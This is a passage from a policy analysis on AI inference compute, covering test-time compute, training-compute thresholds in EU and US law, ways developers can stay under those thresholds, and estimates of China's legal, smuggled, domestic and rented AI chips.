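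People with little hardware can also gain from this kind of inference. Once the improvement is in the weights, they can use the better model for about the same cost as the old one, if the developer releases it or sells access to it.

Reinforcement learning also uses inference during training, and Ord thinks its returns are poor. From OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, he estimates that a developer must scale reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to match the benefit of 100 times more inference at deployment. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats that figure with caution, because OpenAI removed the compute values from the o1 chart and better methods can make the curve much steeper. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as a common one. Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously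 could not do with any amount of test-time compute.

### What the same chips can do

More inference hardware can raise a model's peak performance on one hard task, run more copies of the model at once, or speed up development of the next model. These uses need different amounts of hardware. A cluster of 1,000 H20s, each running the dense model at 1,240 tokens a second, can illustrate the differences.

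The peak needs few chips. At that speed, a single H20 could generate the billion output tokens of the AES project in just over nine days. Mythos Preview may well need far more chip time per token, but even at 50 times as much, generating the tokens would take about half a day of the 1,000 chips' combined capacity. This estimate leaves out the text that agents read, which the H20 processes slowly, and agents that wait for one another cannot use all the chips at once. Still, a well-funded government could probably find the hardware for a few such projects under almost any chip limit, though it would have more trouble getting a model as good as Mythos Preview.

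The number of copies that can run rises in proportion to the number of chips. The 1,000 H20s could run about 41,000 agents at 30 tokens a second each, or produce 7 million answers of 15,000 tokens a day. If each answer takes 720 times as much inference, they can produce only about 10,000 a day. Ord makes the same point about newly trained models. A developer that needs 100 times more inference per task can do only 1% as many tasks with its chips. A limit on hardware therefore restricts how widely a country can use its best AI much more than how well that AI does on a single task.

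To train the next model, the chips could generate 7 million practice attempts a day, each 15,000 tokens long. Their value depends on whether the developer can check the attempts and has a separate cluster fast enough to train on them. This is the hardest of the three uses to measure from outside. Ord warns that a laboratory could improve its best model considerably this way before anyone else knew.

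### Falling costs

The inference needed for a given level of performance falls quickly, which weakens the case that controls on inference chips have a lasting effect. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend as a five- to tenfold reduction each year.

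Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of running a model through a standard set of tests falls much faster, by a median factor of 73 a year. But his estimate is unstable, since weighting the data differently changes the factor to 32,000, or to 27 if he leaves out a group of results that o1's high price distorts. Epoch AI's range is the safer guide, though Epoch warns that the trend may partly reflect tests that small distilled models do unusually well on.

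Much of the fall in cost comes from smaller models. Once a leading model can produce good reasoning, a developer can train a smaller one to imitate it. Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. If costs fall five- to tenfold each year, a country with a tenth of a rival's inference capacity could do the same volume of work at the same level 12 to 17 months later. Export controls would lengthen the delay, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which the country would not have. The country would also need access to the improved models or the ability to make its own.

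Frontier capabilities do not get cheaper in the same way. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looks at what agents cost as they take on longer tasks. Epoch AI objects that he compared only models that were the best available at release, and so missed how cheap each level of ability later became. The objection is fair for a company that can wait for a cheaper model, but less useful to a government worried about who can do something first, since the early versions of a new ability may need the most inference. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, an agent needs $50,000 to copy a complex piece of software when it first becomes able to, and $500 two years later.

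## Laws that count only training compute

Some AI laws treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. If the total passes a set number of operations, the developer must assess risks, publish safety plans or report accidents. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, and lawmakers can use it to regulate only a few powerful models. But the total excludes computation used after release, when test-time compute can make a model more capable.

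### The thresholds and their status

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold based on other evidence. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. The Commission can also change the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so.

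American laws that count training compute usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above it, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ and takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this type, and says all three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

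California is still settling how its law will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as an open design choice. In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Congress has passed no equivalent federal law.

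The United States also tried an export control based on training compute. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS also warned cloud companies to be careful when training an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights.

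The entry never had much effect. Companies had to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, but BIS announced that same month that it would not enforce it. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster reports. That rule also kept the worldwide reach of the chip controls and added the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies. American export policy therefore no longer regulates models by the computation used to train them, and focuses more on how much computing power a customer can use.

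### How a model passes under the line

A model can stay below a training threshold and still perform like one above it:

1. A company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is half of California's threshold, so SB 53 does not treat it as a frontier model.
2. The company, or one of its customers, lets the model write about 110,000 tokens on each hard problem instead of 15,000. This takes roughly 7.2 times as much inference.
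3. By Ord's rule of thumb, that is worth about four times as much pre-training.
4. On those problems, the model performs about as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is twice the threshold.
5. The training total is still 5 × 10²⁵, so the model's extra capability triggers no duty.

The example assumes that the model can make good use of the extra tokens, which many models can't on many tasks. A fourfold error is also not a serious criticism of a threshold that nobody thought was exact. A larger error would matter more. Ord thinks that OpenAI's deep research tool, an agent based on the o3 model, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations, although the tool is technically below that threshold.

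The EU AI Act's presumption, which is based on training compute, would probably have missed DeepSeek's R1, a model comparable to o1. DeepSeek reported that it trained the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active for each. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the Act's threshold. Reinforcement learning would have had to add about 6.7 × 10²⁴ more to reach the threshold.

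Besides using more inference, developers can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging an existing model, according to work by Pistillo and Villalobos summarised in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). These three methods involve some training, so a law can in principle count that compute, but extra inference after release adds nothing to the training total.

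*Beyond Training*, Ansari's September 2026 survey, compared the AI Act, the revoked executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them addresses inference. The survey did not cover the state laws, but SB 53 has the same gap, because its compute total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not customers' use of the model.

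"Silent" is a little too strong for the AI Act. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the training compute total should include work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as synthetic data generation, which is a form of inference. The finding still holds for inference at deployment, the kind that matters in the example above.

### What Anthropic's disclosure does to a 10²⁶ line

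On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. These operation counts include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread that cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic.

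Most of these models would therefore not count as frontier models under a law with a 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic may still be covered, because SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, but its duties to report on new frontier models would not extend to models below it. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to be above 10²⁶, in which case they would still count as frontier models.

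A fixed threshold for training compute may soon be out of date. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and newer training methods are three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with 10²⁶ operations, exactly at the threshold. If Ord's formula holds at that level, a developer that trained with a quarter of that amount could make up the difference with about seven times as much inference. Better training methods and test-time compute both reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so together they make a fixed threshold out of date faster.

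The disclosure also bears on current disputes about where to set the threshold. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. That change would now remove the presumption of high-impact capabilities from most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though it would have made sense if all leading models were well above 10²⁶.

The debate in Washington is about a lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He estimates that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs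 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's statement, published four days after those remarks, shows that 10²⁷ is at least ten times too high for most recent Claude models. Sacks's concern about costs for small companies does not depend on that estimate.

### A lower line for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1 and the hypothetical model above.

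Ord himself objects that a two-part test is more complicated and gives fewer bright lines. Most leading models now reason at length, so the lower line would apply to almost everyone. Many start-ups can also afford to cross it. If training uses 40% of an H100's roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million.

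Lawmakers could answer the cost objection by combining the lower threshold with a revenue test like California's. A start-up would have few duties, or none, until its revenue grew large. But the exemption would also cover a small laboratory with a very capable model, and DeepSeek was little known when it released R1. A better version might ask small developers only for a notification and test results.

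### Counting the inference used in training

Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so a developer that discards nine out of ten attempts in reinforcement learning uses 20 operations on generation for every 6 on training. Leaving out generation would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act already suggests that generation should count, and other laws could include it explicitly.

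Training compute is hard to check. Ansari's hardware paper notes that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to verify them. A developer might also argue that it ran a batch of inference for testing or for customers, and that the outputs only later became training data. If it trains on text from another company's model, it is unclear whose computation the law should count.

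Cloud companies could help, because they already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to avoid detection. It would probably be less accurate here, because generating practice attempts looks much like serving customers. Even so, an auditor with access to a developer's logs could catch large omissions. But counting this inference closes only the smaller part of the gap. If Anthropic's totals include all its reinforcement learning, most of its 2026 models stay under 10²⁶ even with it counted.

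### Testing capability directly

A government could test what a model can do instead of using compute as a stand-in. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues, in work that *Beyond Training* summarises, that risk does not have a stable or steadily rising relationship with training compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards the developer builds and how the developer tests them.

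Test results also depend on how much inference a model is allowed to use. Every model in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises was still improving at 50 million tokens, so a developer that chose a small token budget could get a misleadingly reassuring result. A regulator can partly address this by requiring results at several budgets, including one as large as a well-funded attacker might use. The regulator still could not rule out that someone will find a better way to use inference after the test.

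Testing every model at high budgets would be expensive, which is a reason to keep compute thresholds as a first filter. Pistillo and colleagues take roughly this view, according to Ansari, who summarizes them as saying that thresholds are useful but need to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure. Laboratories would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. They would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better training methods, which a count of operations misses. Kaplan supports developing shared measures but sees a drawback in using loss as a limit, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It cannot reflect test-time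 compute either.

### Duties on deployment

The remaining option is to regulate the use of models after release. One approach would add deployment inference to the training total, but that sum would be a poor measure of danger. Writing one of the 110,000-token answers above with a dense 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, so it would take more than 3 billion such answers to match the 5 × 10²⁵ operations used in training. A popular homework assistant would eventually cross the threshold, even though one very dangerous answer would hardly change the total. Ord objects more generally that thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, whereas this one would depend on how people used them.

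Duties on the companies that run models are more promising. The law could require them to check the identity of large customers, keep records and refuse dangerous requests. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and found that commercial services already use the technology needed for 15 of them.

Monitoring users' queries would intrude on their privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Egan and Heim propose a less intrusive system in which cloud providers track how many chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning at set levels, without looking at the customer's data or code. A project like the $100,000 attack on HAWK could stand out in these records, but so could a great many ordinary businesses.

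The customer could also divide its work among several providers or run a published model on its own chips. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a company or agency backed by a capable state. Deployment duties are therefore a reasonable way to address misuse by customers of American and European services, but they are weak against a Chinese state laboratory.

### Could hardware controls fill the gap?

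Hardware controls can reach that laboratory because they do not depend on its cooperation. They limit how much inference it can run on any model, including one that no training threshold covers. The limit also matters for stolen or published weights because, as Ord points out, whoever obtains them still has to pay for the inference. Now that 4E091 is gone, chip controls are the main American restriction on what a foreign laboratory can do with a closed model's weights.

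But the limits are loose for work on a few hard problems. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre can give a Chinese customer 757 H200s without a licence. At the peak speed that SemiAnalysis recorded for DeepSeek-R1, these chips could generate about 1.8 million 110,000-token answers a day. Long contexts would reduce that number considerably, but a military research team might need only a few hundred answers. The rule is the same whether the customer runs a tutoring service or searches for software vulnerabilities.

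Export controls also don't restrict compute within the United States. A company in California can buy as many chips as it can afford, train a model with just under 10²⁶ operations and run it with any amount of inference compute. Limiting its inference hardware would mean restricting ordinary American data centres.

Chips that measured their own use could connect the two kinds of control. According to Ansari's hardware paper, H100s already contain counters that track operations and memory traffic, but these are meant for debugging, and owners could tamper with them. Secure versions would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Such a meter could show a regulator that a customer had passed a compute limit, but the regulator would need a separate method to find out which model the customer was running.

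## How much inference capacity China can make, buy or rent

A control on inference chips is useful only if it lowers how much inference China can run. Chinese companies get computing power by buying legally imported, smuggled, and Chinese-made chips, and by renting chips abroad. Analysts usually add these up in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. One H100-equivalent corresponds to a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. Like TPP, the unit doesn't measure memory.

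The most detailed count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by the analyst Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
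| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI models would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not consult each other beforehand, but Corvino says they could both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### Huawei's output

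Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in Zakaria's count. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will ship. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty range, that percentage is at most 6%.

Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. The table multiplies Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production by the bandwidth of each chip.

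| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Combined (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 1.6 | 1.20 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 3.2 | 1.38 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4.0 | 0.32 |

Huawei's total, 3.86 million TB/s, equals the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 21 million, or about 18 times as much bandwidth. Nvidia's lead in arithmetic is larger, at about 26 times. Epoch AI is unsure of the exact mix of chips, and its figure for smuggled HBM is speculative because it rests on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

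Chinese companies already use Huawei chips to answer users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, according to a December 2026 statement by DeepSeek, Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, which could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. This is still a better sign for the chips than DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run inference on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

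Datasheet figures probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so developers get less of the chips' peak speed. Huawei's largest installations are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

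Huawei plans to double the arithmetic speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. Most of that gain has to come from more or larger dies in each package, because SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes the processors, expects its next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is meant to have 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, up from 4 TB/s on the 950DT but less than a Rubin GPU has today. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

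### Why memory may matter more than processors

The two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same processor dies, but the 950DT has faster memory than the 950PR. Running the dense 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, each can read at most about 7,100 prompt tokens a second. When writing a single answer, the 950PR can produce about 23 tokens a second and the 950DT about 57. Making more processors without more fast memory would therefore increase China's capacity to read prompts much more than its capacity to write long answers.

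Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck as early as September 2025. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of these this year. In the production table above, foreign HBM supplies about 44% of the bandwidth and Chinese HBM only 25%.

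CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis, the semiconductor research firm, expects it to go from 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But a wafer takes about five months to become a finished accelerator, and other Chinese chip designers will compete for the output. Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

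- **2026:** Nvidia ships nearly 200 times as much arithmetic and 71 times as much memory bandwidth.
- **2028:** Nvidia ships about 100 times as much arithmetic and 32 times as much memory bandwidth.

Those estimates exclude the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. This is a serious omission for inference, because the 950PR has the same memory bandwidth (1.6 TB/s) as Huawei's older 910B, which did use HBM, and Huawei is making enough of them to supply almost a third of its total bandwidth this year. The 950PR is inefficient at decode, but an operator short of better chips could still use it for that. The HBM shortage therefore limits how well and how cheaply China can run large models more than it caps how many tokens China can produce.

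The bottleneck should also shift from memory toward processing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Epoch AI's model assumes HBM is the only limit on production, so Huawei will produce less than estimated if it runs short of processor dies or packaging capacity first.

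More smuggled HBM would raise Huawei's output but not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Smuggled chips

The highest recent estimate of chip smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on 4 December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. To convert power to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses about 945 per megawatt for the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, three times Zakaria's estimate. But the SemiAnalysis estimate covers almost another year of smuggling, and the number of chips would be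 lower if its figure includes power for cooling.

SemiAnalysis has private data, but its published evidence comes from trade statistics. When a company ships a server from Taiwan to Malaysia and someone else sends it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues calculated that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. Ordinary servers cost far less, so they concluded that many of these were AI servers. The average rose sharply in 2026. They put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for the year.

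Most of the 75-fold discrepancy could exist without any smuggling. Every legal server that passes through a third country adds to it, and Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that import and export records never match exactly and that this customs category includes general-purpose servers. The average price is the stronger evidence, but it cannot identify the chip inside a server, and part of its increase may be due to memory, which became much more expensive in 2026.

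The published figures also account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. In the largest smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI estimates held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all $11 billion went on restricted chips at the same price, it would buy only about 350,000 chips, or 620,000 H100-equivalents, which would use roughly 0.6 gigawatts. The rest of SemiAnalysis's figure must come from earlier years, from chips that entered by other routes, or from an overestimate. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-exports from the United States.

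Epoch AI used a different method. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages two calculations:

1. **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up for smuggling that nobody had detected, assuming that authorities and journalists find about a quarter of it. The median was 530,000.
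2. **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own shipments. The median was 700,000.

The detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI can only place it between 10% and 80%. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total. The Megaspeed case is much weaker. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips are not necessarily in China.

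Zakaria's estimate and Epoch AI's resale calculation both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The think tank estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but gave a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a global supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). His written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), contains no estimate of the quantity smuggled. He wrote that no company could stop smuggling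 alone, that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens because it is against Nvidia's interest, but it does not help to choose between Epoch AI's estimate and SemiAnalysis's.

Smuggled chips are probably more useful for inference than for training. Zakaria doubts that buyers can run them in very large clusters, because Nvidia would not service the machines. Inference does not need such clusters, and one broken server does not stop the others.

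### Chips rented abroad

Before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not import. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, their total TPP is nearly 50 times the level at which a data centre now needs a licence. Alibaba and ByteDance were using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Many Chinese customers had reserved capacity there for five to seven years. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in August.

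Nobody knows how much compute China rents, because cloud companies do not publish it. Zakaria's median estimate is about a million H100-equivalents, which would make renting China's largest source of compute. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, got a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from published reports of actual deals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it. The upper figure is the amount China could conceivably rent. To get it, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracted those that China owns, those belonging to companies that do not rent out chips, and those reserved for leading American laboratories.

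Companies reacted to the November rule before BIS published it. Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported on 12 November that Chinese firms were trying to reserve foreign capacity in case Washington tightened its rules (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). After BIS issued the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues add that some data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks had put related loans on hold.

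AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the price of Tencent's deal, that would be about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of Zakaria's estimate for all rented compute. This conversion is very rough because contracts vary in length and delayed projects may still go ahead.

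Most of this is capacity that Chinese companies had hoped to get. They may not have lost much of what they already rent, because existing providers have a 90-day grace period until 17 February 2027 and BIS may grant some licences. BIS did not say how much compute the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

The rule could also reduce training abroad more than inference. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running inference overseas. This is plausible because a company can split its inference among unconnected data centres that each stay below the TPP threshold, which it cannot do with a large training run. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

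### Are Chinese laboratories short of inference?

People at Chinese AI companies say they are short of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day trip to several of these companies, concludes that shortages are holding back Chinese AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry, which is roughly right if rented chips are left out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Zakaria's figures for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Chinese AI companies seek to rent compute in Southeast Asia*, Zhipu and Alibaba have warned of a widening gap with the United States, and Chinese companies are trying to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips.

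These accounts are weaker evidence than a company limiting its own service, as DeepSeek did after releasing R1 in early 2025. AI labs everywhere want more chips, and a Chinese company has reasons to complain to its investors or government about a shortage. A company may also want Rubin chips because they produce tokens at lower cost, rather than because it lacks chips.

Money may be part of the explanation too. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the Journal describes American competitors as better funded and first in line for Rubin. A company that cannot outbid Microsoft for scarce chips would be short of compute even without export controls. Corvino's demand-side estimate does not settle the question, because it starts from the models that Chinese companies train and serve and so cannot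 count the users they turned away.

The shortage may also be uneven. Chinese chips are spread among dozens of developers, so one company can run out while another has idle machines. That would explain why there are complaints of scarcity despite the earlier reports of unused data centres. Most likely, some leading laboratories are constrained, and export controls are one of several causes.

### The gap in arithmetic and the gap in memory bandwidth

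Zakaria lists chip counts as well as H100-equivalents, so we can estimate China's memory bandwidth. The table covers Nvidia and Huawei chips, using each model's bandwidth. For smuggled and rented chips, it assumes about 3.2 to 3.3 TB/s per H100-equivalent, which is close to the ratio for both the H100 and the B200.

| Stock at about the end of 2025 | Total TPP (billion) | Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) |
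|---|---|---|
| H20s | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Other Nvidia chips bought legally | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled chips | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| **Total inside China** | **25.2** | **11.4** |
| Rented abroad | 16.2 | 3.3 |
| Five largest American owners | 225 | 45–68 |

The last row covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned 71% of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI. It uses King's total of 20 million H100-equivalents. The bandwidth range assumes that their chips' ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic is between the B200's and the H200's, which is higher. Some of these chips are in data centres that serve Chinese customers.

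On these figures, the five American companies have about nine times as much arithmetic capacity as all the chips in China but only four to six times as much memory bandwidth. The H20 accounts for almost all of the difference. The 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold legally before April 2025 provide 14% of the arithmetic capacity in China and more than half of the memory bandwidth. They have more bandwidth than Huawei will add in 2026. If each of them ran the dense 70-billion-parameter model at the earlier limit of 1,240 tokens a second, together they could write about 10 billion answers of 15,000 tokens every day. Larger models, broken chips and inefficiency would reduce that number a lot.

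Several of the inputs are uncertain. The table omits about 1.2 million chips from smaller Chinese makers, which would add to both of China's totals. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate instead of Zakaria's would make both gaps slightly smaller. But H100-equivalents understate the performance of newer American chips, which gain speed from 4-bit arithmetic, so the real arithmetic gap is probably wider than ninefold.

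ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, also by Corvino, argues that a stock of many weak chips does worse at inference than its total arithmetic capacity suggests. He imagines two countries with equal arithmetic capacity. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the fastest, and the other has about 7 million, most of them older or inference-oriented chips such as the H20. He concludes that slow memory would leave much of the second country's capacity unused. This holds for Huawei's older chips and for models that have to be spread over many of them, but not for the H20. If only a quarter of the second country's 6.5 million weaker chips were H20s, they alone would have about 6.5 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than all the first country's chips combined.

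American companies are now adding capacity much faster than China. If the same five companies buy 71% of Nvidia's 2026 output, and Huawei's production is China's only addition, the gap by the end of the year will be about twelvefold in arithmetic and six- to eightfold in memory bandwidth. If smugglers also brought in the 620,000 H100-equivalents that $11 billion might buy, the arithmetic gap would narrow to about tenfold. Those chips would add about 70% as much arithmetic capacity as Huawei's output for the year.

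## The argument over selling inference-capable chips to China

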